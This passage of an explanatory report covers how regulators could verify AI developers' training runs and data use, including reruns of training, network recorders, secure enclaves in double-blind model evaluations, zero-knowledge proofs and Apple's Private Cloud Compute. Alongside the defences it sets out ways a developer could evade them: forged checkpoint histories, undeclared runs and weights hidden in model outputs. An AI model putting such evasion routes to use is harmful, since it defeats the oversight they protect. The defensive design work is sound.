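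One remedy is for the developer to store its rounding decisions so that the facility can round the same way. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of storage and presents a method that avoids it. Its software runs on ordinary processors and imitates the exact arithmetic that Nvidia's chips use to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), which is most of the work in training. The only information it needs about the original hardware is which GPU was used. In tests on several generations of chips and several number formats, it reproduced every multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices exactly.

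If the same method worked for a whole training step, the inspector could drop the tolerance and demand identical weights. He could then detect even a single missing medical record, if he happened to check the right segment. But a training step also includes other calculations and adds up results from thousands of chips. Ordinary processors are also slow at this kind of work. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitating AI chips costs around 10,000 times as much as using them. For now, *Hawkeye* seems most useful for settling a dispute over a particular multiplication.

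### Why a false record could still pass

Exact arithmetic wouldn't prove that a training record is genuine. A rerun shows that one checkpoint leads to the next, but a forger may be able to invent a different series of checkpoints that leads to the same final weights.

The simplest way for a developer to cheat is to claim that the logged weights were the random starting point, before any training. Shavit prevents this by requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, so the inspector can regenerate them. The rule also stops a developer from splitting one long run into several short ones.

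Subtler forgeries have passed the original version of proof-of-learning. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Choi and colleagues proposed a check in 2023 that withstands several known attacks. But it works only for supervised learning, where the training examples come with the right answers, and it assumes that a model temporarily fits too closely to the data it has just seen, which may not always be true.

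Shavit sets out what a satisfactory protocol must do. It should accept a true record almost every time and use at most a set amount of computing, J. Any forgery that uses less computing than another amount, F, should be unlikely to succeed. F has to be large, because a determined cheat might use twice the computing of the original run to hide that run. Nobody has proved that any practical protocol meets these conditions. A proof would have to cover every possible method of forgery, including those nobody has thought of, and the known checks rely on rules of thumb about what real training looks like.

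*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also says that replaying checkpoints takes little compute but gives only statistical guarantees. A cryptographic proof of the whole computation would be stronger, but Shavit considers such proofs too inefficient for long training runs on models with billions of weights.

The inspector still has two advantages. The developer must commit to its record before learning how it will be tested, so the inspector can build up a stock of secret tests, much as the IAEA keeps some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity secret. The inspector can also require the developer to commit to its settings and the order of its data before training starts. A forger would then have to plan a false training history leading to a model snapshot that doesn't exist yet. This requirement is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts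 at a task and much of the data is produced during training.

I expect a forged record to be a serious worry with a hostile state and a smaller one with a company. A company would need several engineers to build the forgery and keep quiet about it, and it couldn't be sure which tests the forgery had to pass.

### Progress since 2023

Shavit's protocol depends on firmware that most existing chips don't have. Cankaya and colleagues have since worked out how to take fingerprints outside the chips, using the network taps described earlier. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass fibre, sends the same light to both sides, so neither has to trust a processor that the other controls. The developer can see every hash that goes to the inspector and confirm that nothing else goes with it.

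Their device also evens out message timing and rewrites spare fields in network headers, where a developer could otherwise hide data. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. But taps at the edge of a data centre can only expose results as they leave, and don't directly reveal a secret training run inside. The design also leaves the exact replay of computations to others.

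Some treaty proposals also include rerunning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft articles under which a central technical body would coordinate the rerunning of declared work. If that body decided that the available checks were insufficient, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. A domestic regulator could hardly require this routinely, but the prospect of a shutdown would give a developer a strong reason to keep good records.

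The facility itself is less far along. In 2026, Ansari still cited Shavit's neutral cluster as a proposal, and nobody seems to have run the full protocol on a frontier model yet.

### Running costs

Shavit lists three sources of ongoing overhead: pausing chips for snapshots, storing training records and rerunning segments of training. He expects all three to grow in proportion to the developer's computing. He thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

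The pauses could be the biggest burden. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, each chip stops once every ten days, but in a fleet of 100,000, a chip stops about every nine seconds. In a large run, the other chips may have to wait for it. If each pause lasted a second, a run that used the whole fleet could lose almost 12 per cent of its time.

Shavit therefore advises taking as few snapshots as possible. If each chip took one every hundred days, the loss would fall to about 1 per cent. By his equation, the inspector would then need to examine 46 chips a month instead of 13, which seems a worthwhile trade-off.

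Shavit hopes for less exact tests that would use less computing and check only certain properties of a run, followed by a full rerun if something looked wrong.

### Keeping up with new chips

A facility full of H100s will be a poor match for a developer that has moved to newer chips. Shavit suggests a separate trusted cluster for each type of chip. The regulator could require a developer to hand over a randomly drawn batch of any new type before starting a reportable run on that type. The facility would also have to keep the old chips for as long as it might need to check old records.

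Baker and colleagues suggest, as a fallback, that the developer convert its code to run on the inspector's hardware. The results would match only approximately, but the inspector wouldn't have to rely on chips that might contain a hidden flaw. To save money, the inspector could copy one typical group of the developer's machines instead of a whole cluster.

### Finding undeclared chips

Inspectors can randomly sample only the chips on their list. Shavit proposes a directory tracking every AI chip from the factory to its current owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, so counting chips at the factory is realistic. Each examination also tests the directory, because the developer has to produce the exact chip the inspector selected. If a shipment disappears, its last holder must account for it.

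A domestic regulator can't monitor foreign factories, so it would need help from other governments or have to start from customs and sales records. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use when Shavit wrote, and governments may never find some of them. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that tracking chips is better than searching for secret data centres, because many small centres may soon be able to train one model together.

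Declared chips can also do undeclared work, so the inspector still has to compare the recorded chip-hours with the fleet's total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* uses a similar comparison to show that a developer didn't train a forbidden model.

Power meters can help estimate the total amount of computing, but they can't replace rerunning the declared jobs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a meter can't confirm that the declared work ran. The developer also controls the clock speeds, number formats and idle states of its machines, so the inspector can't simply convert electricity use into a number of operations. The inspector needs to confirm the declared jobs by rerunning them before using the meter to estimate how much computing capacity is left for undeclared ones.

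### Protecting the facility from thieves

Any facility that holds several developers' secrets will attract foreign intelligence services. Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data centre today is believed to be able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking skills, and that reaching that level of security will take years.

Rerunning makes the danger worse because every checkpoint is a complete copy of the model at that point in training. A checkpoint from the last week is worth nearly as much as the finished model. The inspector can't exclude that week from checks, because the developer would then know it could cheat during that time.

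The best protection against theft is to keep training data out of the facility most of the time. Developers should store their own training records and give the facility only hashes until a check begins. The facility should then admit one developer at a time, take in only the chosen segments, and destroy the drives before the next developer arrives. A thief would have only the few days of a check to steal that developer's data. The inspector could also postpone checking segments from the end of a run until the developer has released a better model, though this would delay the verdict.

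Harack and colleagues suggest having several neutral facilities in different jurisdictions, mainly so that they can check each other's results. This would also limit what a single break-in could expose, but only if the facilities divided the work. If each received a copy of the same model, a thief could steal it from any one of them.

Another recommendation is to publish the designs and pay outsiders who find flaws in them. Outsiders should spend a period attacking a new facility with mock data inside. Until that period is over, the regulator could use the facility for job records and leave the weights of the newest models in the developer's own building.

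## Checking without moving the data

An inspector can check a developer's model weights, training text and users' conversations in the developer's own building, without creating a copy elsewhere that thieves could steal. In a secure enclave, a program both sides have agreed on reads the files and returns only the answer. Recorders on the network links fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that the inspector can later test random samples. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer proves mathematically that a statement about its files is true without revealing anything else about them.

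### How two parties share an enclave

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave's protections build on the chip's signing key, which comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also makes a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in working memory. That key disappears when the enclave stops.

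The inspector can interpret the signed hash only if he has access to the source code and compiling it always produces identical files. Huawei's inspectors in Banbury spent a decade pursuing the second condition. When both conditions hold, a single honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and getting a different hash.

A dishonest operator might change the software and then resend an old, valid report. To prevent this, the inspector sends a random number that the chip must include in its signed report. The report also contains an encryption key that the enclave made when it started. If the hospital encrypts its list of medical records with that key, only the software the inspector checked can decrypt the list.

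This approach still requires some trust, because nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers of software on their processors. Trask and colleagues argue that these layers are the same for every customer, so an operator can't alter them to target one victim. In their view, a user's data are safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against the user.

Testing a commercial model is harder because the code can be as secret as the data. The developer's code reveals how the model works, and the evaluator's code reveals what the test looks for. Normally, each side would read the other's code to make sure it doesn't copy out private data. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out passages of its code. A program then checks that the hidden passages use only approved functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none that can send data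 out of the enclave.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined tested an enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, were used in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. A researcher wrote the test using mock files, Anthropic and the institute read and signed the code, and the enclave sent the result only to that researcher.

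The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds. People spent the other 96 per cent of the time preparing and approving the computation. They faced so much technical detail that some asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. The outside researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which was harmless for GPT-2 but would worry the owner of a commercial model.

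In August 2026, Google announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller and older models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call the tests double-blind because the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

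AVERI took its questions from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety test produced by the MLCommons consortium. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute wrote questions meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both had good reason to keep their questions secret. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who in 2024 found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models they examined.

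The procedure works like this:

1. One party rents the enclave. It can switch the machine off but has no other special power.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
3. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its model or test.
4. Each sends its real files and code to the enclave over an encrypted link, with secret passages of code blacked out.
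5. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the code after both approvals and sends the result to the party or parties they chose. The host then closes the enclave.

AVERI's staff decrypted Gemini's answers and judged them. The technical report gives no scores, so it is evidence about the procedure but not about Gemini's safety.

The tests also didn't fully implement the design. Google couldn't rebuild the model from open-source parts without a large engineering effort, so some of the code was neither inspected nor on the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The source code of the enclave's operating system is open, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact files because building them requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

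Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and took part in the check on that cloud. This hardly affected the safety of the weights, which stayed on Google's machines, but it left the questions more exposed. The enclave made it unlikely that they would end up in Google's training data by accident, which is probably the main danger with a cooperative company, but AVERI still had to trust Google not to cheat on purpose. A regulator that suspected a developer of breaking the rules would need a different cloud company, or at least someone else to verify the attestation.

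The two tests are good evidence that two organisations can keep weights and test questions secret from each other. They did not examine how much computing Google had used, what text it had trained on or how it treated users' data. Inspecting the invented developer would need different programs, which nobody has yet run in an enclave on a commercial developer's real records.

Model size is another obstacle. The Gemini tests used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs at least 25 such chips to hold it. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters. OpenMined warned in its 2024 trial report that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal a model's secrets.

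### What an enclave costs

The report on the Gemini tests cites an Nvidia figure of less than 5 per cent for the loss of speed, which was not measured on Gemini. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports less than 1 per cent extra delay for a 32-billion-weight model with long inputs on an H100. The slowdown is greater when an inspector looks inside the model.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators need access to more than a model's answers, which can leave risks hidden. Tlaie, at the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, has since designed an enclave system to provide that access. Pour Demain published his architecture report, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, in May 2026. In his design, an interface gives the evaluator signals from inside the model without the raw weights, and a release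 gate limits how much information leaves the enclave. The enclaves are ready for production, according to the report's abstract, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

Pour Demain tested part of its design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight Nvidia H200 chips. The test measured speed and put no secrets at risk, because the model's weights are public. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) summarises the results for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves. The enclave slowed the work by 33 to 38 per cent when a tool from the British institute was copying out the model's internal signals, and by 6.7 per cent in ordinary use.

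The difference comes from traffic between the main processor and the AI chips. Producing one token takes hundreds of operations. Normally the software records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. The replay would skip the inspection tool, so the main processor has to send each operation separately, and in an enclave it must encrypt each message. This explanation is credible even though Tinfoil has an interest in a favourable account, because sending the operations separately without the tool caused nearly the same slowdown.

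The inspection tool slows testing more than the enclave does. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that a test took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use, 1.567 seconds with the tool alone, and 2.168 seconds with both. With both, a day's testing would take almost five days, which is acceptable for an occasional audit but too slow for a service with customers waiting.

An enclave might also help to count operations. The Future of Life Institute's *hardware backed compute governance* suggests that secure hardware could prove how many times a training run went through its data, and so whether the run crossed a threshold. The proof would cover only training that the developer chose to do in an enclave, so a developer could hide a run by using other chips.

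### Guarding the machines

Researchers have shown that people with physical access to a machine can defeat some enclaves, so an enclave at the developer's site needs guards. For the medical search, the developer and the regulator could put twenty servers in one locked room, with a guard from each side at the door and cameras pointed at the racks.

Keeping two guards on duty around the clock takes about ten staff, which would cost about $1 million a year at an assumed $100,000 each. The guarding has to start when the two sides choose the machines, because a chip altered earlier could give a false report later. Attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is, so the inspector must also match the chip's identity to a machine in the guarded room.

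Guards can't fix flaws in an enclave's software. Trail of Bits, a security company, audited the enclaves in which WhatsApp runs AI on users' messages. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), describes several flaws that broke the promised privacy, all of which WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has since patched. Some inputs were not measured, so a valid attestation did not cover them. An inspection enclave would need a similar audit before anyone trusted it with patients' records.

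Even an imperfect enclave can protect users from legal demands. The blogger deeglaze thinks in *Move fast, make shit* that customers must still trust whoever hosts their data, because no system is unbreakable. But an honest host can't quietly hand over data it can't read. That protection would have mattered to ChatGPT's users when a court ordered OpenAI to keep and produce their conversations.

### Recording what crosses the network

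An enclave gives the inspector evidence about the programs it runs, but not about the developer's other chips, where a hidden training run would be. Cankaya and colleagues designed their network taps for that problem. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would sit just inside the point where a data centre decrypts internet traffic, so it could fingerprint the traffic in readable form.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds a complete inspection around such recorders. It is a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and it assumes two rival states. For the invented developer and its regulator, the procedure would go like this:

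1. A recorder on each link hashes groups of network packets without interpreting them. It adds no time stamps, because somebody could hide data in their last digits.
2. Both sides receive the hashes through an optical splitter and note when they arrive. The developer recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic.
3. The developer stores the traffic and lists what each series of hashes represents, such as an answer to a customer or a file download.
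4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and sends his choice over a one-way link into a sealed room in the data centre.
5. The developer supplies the traffic behind those hashes, with the model version and settings that produced it.
6. Three small clusters in the room check the hashes, recompute the answers and test them against the rules. The developer trusts one cluster, the inspector another and a third party the last.
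7. If the clusters reach the same verdict, both sides receive it. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation starts.

A single hash can cover packets from more than one conversation. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two users receive answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. To explain that hash, the developer has to send both users' prompts into the room, where only machines read them.

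The recomputation needs powerful AI chips, which are too complicated for either side to examine fully. Cankaya therefore pairs them with a simple device that its owner can check. The device gives the chips the prompt, the model and the settings, but not the answer the developer claims to have sent, and then compares that answer with the one the chips produce. Compromised chips can't copy an answer they never received, so the easiest way for them to produce it is to run the computation.

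If the developer can't produce the traffic behind a hash, it fails the check immediately. If recomputing the work gives a different answer, the result is less conclusive, because the cause could be a false record or a technical fault. An inspector's cluster could also be programmed to leak information by reporting a false mismatch as a "yes" signal to someone outside, so the parties would need to agree on a maximum number of faults.

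### Why the traffic stays on site

Cankaya and colleagues propose sending the sampled traffic to a separate facility. In his later draft, Cankaya keeps it in a sealed room in the developer's data centre. Not even an encrypted copy leaves, because a thief could store it until somebody obtained the key. The room might need only three racks, so the two sides could guard it far more closely than a whole data centre. Keeping the traffic on site also avoids shipping it, which would be a burden if a working system screened millions of jobs a day, as Cankaya expects.

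Inspectors still receive hashes of the data, and careless hashing could expose what users received. Models choose from a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens. If the recorder hashed each token separately in a predictable package, an inspector could hash all 200,000 possibilities and look up every token a user received. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an inspector with one specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens in a month. They propose putting at least ten tokens in each package or hashing a hundred packets together.

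Storage may be a greater threat to privacy. By one calculation, a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second would fill up to 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million worth of drives. That is less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre, and better packaging would greatly reduce it. But the developer would have to keep every user's conversations, including deleted ones, for as long as the inspector might ask for them. Even if the system never showed the inspector a conversation, it could create an archive that a court could order the developer to hand over.

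A regulator could limit the damage by drawing its samples every week and letting the developer delete everything else after, say, thirty days. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to search old records with better software, and deletion would limit that. For a domestic regulator, that loss seems acceptable.

### What recorders could miss

To look for a hidden run, the inspector compares the recorded work with what the chips could have done. If a fleet can produce 200 million tokens a second but sent out 120 million, 40 per cent of its capacity is unexplained. Idle chips need a separate test. Cankaya suggests filling their memory with random numbers and asking for some of the numbers back within a time limit, because a chip full of random numbers has no room for a model. Filling the memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their built-in drives would take hours.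 Experiments with this method have only just begun.

Recorders at the edge of a data centre can miss a training run that stays inside. To monitor training, Cankaya would either draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or put recorders on the cluster's internal links, which carry far more data.

A developer could also smuggle out a secretly trained model by hiding its weights in answers to customers. Language models choose words partly at random, and recomputation has to allow for small rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this lets a developer hide about 0.1 bits per token. For the invented fleet at full output, that is 20 megabits a second, enough to send out two terabytes of weights in about nine days. Software that gives identical results every time would prevent most of this, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published some.

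For the medical records, a recorder would fingerprint training text as it entered the building. The developer could then no longer train on one copy and show the inspector another, unless the text was already inside. The developer could still bring in 10,000 records disguised as customers' prompts, since they take up only about 40 megabytes. To catch that, the search would have to cover customers' prompts too, and it would then flag a patient who had pasted in her own file.

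These checks work only if data can't get out except through the recorders, so guards and sensors have to rule out radio signals, extra cables and messages hidden in the power supply. Nobody has built the full device. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They point to commercial equipment that works at such speeds. Cankaya's target is for the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

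### Zero-knowledge proofs

Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. She is right every time if the colours differ, but if the balls are identical she has to guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

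A zero-knowledge proof gives the same guarantees for statements about computer files:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, an honest developer can convince the inspector.
- **Soundness:** if it is false, a cheating developer fails except with a tiny probability, which designers often set near 1 in 2^128.
- **Zero knowledge:** the inspector learns only that the statement is true. Formally, a program without access to the secret could produce a record that looks just like the real exchange. Ben could have written down Ana's correct answers himself, because he knew when he had swapped the balls.

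Software turns a computation into a very large set of equations. The developer then proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them and match the hashes it handed over earlier. For this step, both sides have to trust the mathematics, the software and the translation of the rule into equations, but not a chip, a guard or a cloud company. The proof can't show that the chips used the hashed files, so the inspector still needs recorders or chip logs to check that.

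The main drawback is the time it takes to produce a proof. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo presented zkLLM, which could prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model in under 15 minutes. An AI chip does such a pass in a fraction of a second. Training is even harder to prove. Kaizen, another system from 2024, took about 15 minutes for each training step of an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. The invented developer's model has 100,000 times as many.

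At an assumed slowdown of 1,000 times, proving the developer's whole 29-day run would take the entire fleet 79 years. Cankaya therefore treats proofs as a fallback until they require less computing, and would apply them only to random samples.

With sampling, which the 2026 scheme *OVIG* also uses, the inspector gets proof of the sampled steps but only a probability that the others were reported honestly. The proofs can also take more computing than the run itself. If the developer divides its run into 10,000 segments and proves 300 of them, and proving a segment takes 1,000 times as much computing as running it, the proofs take thirty times as much computing as the whole run. To keep the proofs to 1 per cent of the run's computing, the developer could prove only a hundred-thousandth of the work, or ten steps in a run of a million. Proving ten steps would be as unlikely to expose a false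 record as rerunning ten segments.

### Which method fits which question

The medical search suits an enclave best. A developer can write a zero-knowledge proof only about data it holds, so the hospital would first have to give the developer the list of patients' records. In an enclave, each side can keep its data secret. The search also doesn't need AI chips, so it can run on ordinary processors, whose enclaves are older and better tested than those on AI chips.

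A proof is a better choice for the job records because the developer already has all the data, and adding up the operations in 100,000 short entries is a small computation for current proof software. Without needing a guarded room, the regulator would learn that no chain of jobs exceeded 10^26 operations without a matching report.

| Question | Best method today | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
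| Are the listed medical records in the declared training data? | A search in an enclave, in a guarded room at the developer's site | Whether the developer also trained on other data |
| Do the job records contain a large run that the developer didn't report? | A zero-knowledge proof, or a small enclave | Whether the job records are true and complete |
| Did the chips do a large run that appears in no record? | Visits to the racks, a comparison of chip-hours and power readings | A run disguised as ordinary work |

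Recorders could narrow the gap in the last row, but only after someone has built them and let hostile experts try to get around them. A regulator could begin with a single rack and a matching set of checking machines.

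## Showing outsiders that the inspector could not take private data

Suppose the regulator runs the medical search in a guarded enclave and announces that it found no matches. A patient then asks whether the inspector kept a copy of her file. The regulator could reply that the inspector promised not to look at it, did not look at it, or could not have looked at it, and each reply needs different evidence.

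A promise needs only a signature and a penalty for breaking it. The European Commission's outside experts give this kind of assurance.

Only a complete record can show that an inspector did not look at private data. It has to cover every query, every file that left and everyone who entered the room, and someone other than the inspector has to keep it. If even one cable goes unrecorded, the record would be consistent with both an honest inspection and a theft. The EU rule that lets the Commission have a developer's logging switched off could remove this evidence, unless a third party keeps its own log.

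The claim that an inspector could not have looked at private data is a claim about equipment, so outsiders can test it before any real data arrive. They can read the code and attack a copy of the system filled with invented records. The claim also covers future inspectors. But it always depends on conditions, and the regulator should state them as narrowly as a safe's rating does. A safe rated TL-15 should withstand fifteen minutes of work by an expert with common power tools. The rating doesn't cover an hour's work, or a burglar who has bribed someone for the combination.

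### Publish the assumptions and every data path

For the medical search, the regulator's published assumptions might be:

- The thief may be the inspector, a guard or an engineer, but the two sides' guards don't work together.
- The thief has unlimited time to study the software but can't open a server without breaking a seal.
- The chip's manufacturer hasn't built in a secret way to read the enclave or lost its signing keys.
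- Nobody can break the encryption or the hash function.

If it later emerges that guards on both sides took bribes, everyone will know that the claim no longer holds.

Apple has published assumptions like these for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service that runs AI requests from Apple devices on servers in data centres. *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical overview from 2024, describes an attacker who can physically reach a server and might extract the data it is processing. Apple claims that the attacker couldn't target a chosen user, because requests arrive without the user's name or internet address and each server can decrypt only a small share of them. It doesn't claim to stop every such attack.

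The regulator also needs a map of every route by which data could leave. For the medical search, it might look like this:

| Path | What should travel along it | How private data could escape | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's data cable | Training text, inward only | The program sends data back | A link that physically carries signals one way |
| Hospital's drive | The encrypted list, inward only | Someone keeps the drive | A key that only the approved program receives |
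| Result line | "Match", "no match" or "could not run" | Extra text, or a message hidden in the timing | Fixed form and fixed release time |
| Fault reports | Numbered error codes | An error message that quotes a record | A short list of permitted codes |
| Power supply | Electricity | A pattern in the power use | Batteries and shielding |
| Disks and spare parts | Nothing, after the check | Data left on a disk | Encryption, then shredding |
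| Staff | Nothing | Notes, photographs, memory | No training text on any screen |

The most dangerous path for private data to leak through is one missing from the regulator's public map, so the regulator should pay outsiders who find missing paths. Because thieves can read the map too, the regulator can leave out guard rosters and camera positions, which it can change, but it shouldn't leave out any cables.

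### Let others rebuild the code

Next, the regulator publishes the source code of the search program and all the software it runs on, with the exact tools and instructions for building them. A privacy group can then rebuild the program and compare its hash with the one the enclave signs. Inspectors of Huawei's equipment struggled for years to make this comparison, but a search program written for the purpose can be much smaller than Huawei's software and can be designed from the start to produce identical builds.

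The developer should first commit to its training data. The regulator then publishes the code, waits perhaps thirty days for outsiders to read it, and runs the search. The hospital's list and settings such as the number of words that must match can stay encrypted. The published code would set limits on that number, so an inspector couldn't secretly lower it until every file matched.

Attestation only identifies the code, so somebody still has to read it, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) explains that a server needs access to a request to answer it, and could store it. No cryptographic protocol can force a machine to delete data, so deletion depends on the software. The medical search has the same weakness, because the program needs access to the patients' records to compare them.

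### Keep a log that nobody can quietly edit

In a simple append-only log, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 300, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 301. To hide the change, they have to rewrite every later entry, which changes the newest hash. Anyone who saved the previous newest hash will notice. Larger logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so a phone can check one entry without downloading the rest.

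A dishonest log keeper could still show the hospital one version of the log and the developer another. To detect this, the hospital, the developer and a few privacy groups can publish weekly the newest hash each has seen, and compare them.

For each check, the log would record the software's hash, the machines used, the people who approved the query, the time, and the number of bytes sent out. The text of a query might reveal a secret test, so the regulator can log a hash of the text combined with a random number, then publish the text after retiring the test. This would address much of the developers' objection to having their logs switched off.

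The log covers only what the machines record. An inspector who photographs a screen leaves no entry.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

PCC is the most useful precedent, because it already combines public software, attestation and a log in a service for ordinary people. Apple describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Apple takes detailed images of each server's parts at the factory and seals the server. Several teams check it again at the data centre while an observer from outside the company watches.
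2. Apple enters the hash of every software release in a public append-only log.
3. The user's device asks a server for its attestation and looks for the hash in the log.
4. If it finds the hash, the device encrypts the request so that only a few approved servers can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The server answers and deletes the request. It has no remote login for Apple's staff, and only certain kinds of technical record can leave it.

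The fourth step makes the log effective. In most services, a user who distrusts a new version has to find out about it and stop using the service, but here the device refuses automatically.

Since October 2024, anyone with a suitable Mac has been able to check the log, download the releases and run them in a simulated server, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple offers up to $1 million for a way to take control of a server from outside, and up to $250,000 for access to users' requests. But it has published source code for only some components, so researchers have to analyse much of the system in its compiled form, and the licence limits how they can use the published code. Apple may also publish a release's software up to 90 days after its hash enters the log. A harmful version could therefore handle requests for three months before any outsider had read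 it, although Apple couldn't later remove the evidence that it existed. Inspections are planned in advance, so a regulator doesn't need that delay.

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises a public-style, append-only ledger of all the hardware here too. For parts that could leak users' data, attestation must rely on at least two independent manufacturers. Google Cloud says that it and Apple built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect them. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* notes that users now have to trust more companies, firmware and supply chains. Apple said in June that the Google machines would reach the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview, and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

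Apple also commissions a limited outside audit of PCC and publishes a report every quarter. The auditors examine how Apple prepares, checks and protects the servers, but give no assurance about its AI services. The latest report, by EY (2026), found those controls effective but didn't examine physical security at the outside companies that house some of the machines. Under the report's terms, most members of the public may not rely on it.

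Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* reports that a researcher, Drinor Selmanaj, has since received $150,000 for finding a flaw that let him divert technical records about requests. He worked only in Apple's research environment and never saw the content of a request, but he could see which app had sent it, the kind of task and how long the request was. Attestation gave identical results for a tampered server and a clean one. Apple fixed the flaw in a release named in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public register of security flaws.

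That episode is better evidence for letting outsiders examine the software than for the security of Apple's system. An outsider found the flaw because Apple had let him run the software, and anyone can now read about it. But five careful requirements and a public log hadn't prevented it. In a medical search, revealing lengths alone could do harm, since an unusually long file might identify a patient.

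The hospital could copy the refusal in the fourth step by releasing the key to its list only to software whose hash is in the public log. The developer's storage computers could do the same with the training data. Users whose conversations are already on the developer's machines hold no such key, so they would depend on the developer's computers to refuse software that isn't in the log.

### Invite people to steal invented records

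Trying to steal data can reveal leaks that reading the code misses. To test for these, an organiser independent of the regulator fills a copy of the facility with mock training text and adds records of 1,000 invented patients, each with a random twelve-digit number. Independent teams then get an inspector's powers to write queries, sit at the operator's desk and handle the equipment. A team succeeds if it can produce one of the numbers outside the room by any route. A blind guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching one.

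The organiser can put different batches of patients in different places, such as the hospital's list, the disks and the users' conversations. The number that gets out then shows where the leak began.

If each attempt has a probability p of extracting a number, and the attempts are independent, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest leak rate that still fits a clean result at 95 per cent confidence:

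p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 300 attempts leaks data, the upper limit on the leak rate, p, is 0.0099, or about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For n attempts without a leak, the limit is roughly 3/n. Ten such attempts show only that the rate is below 26 per cent, while a limit of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 attempts.

Even a one per cent chance of success per attempt would give a thief who could try 100 times a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The test attempts must also differ from one another. If ten teams each repeat one trick thirty times, and the machine responds the same way every time, the result is closer to ten trials than 300.

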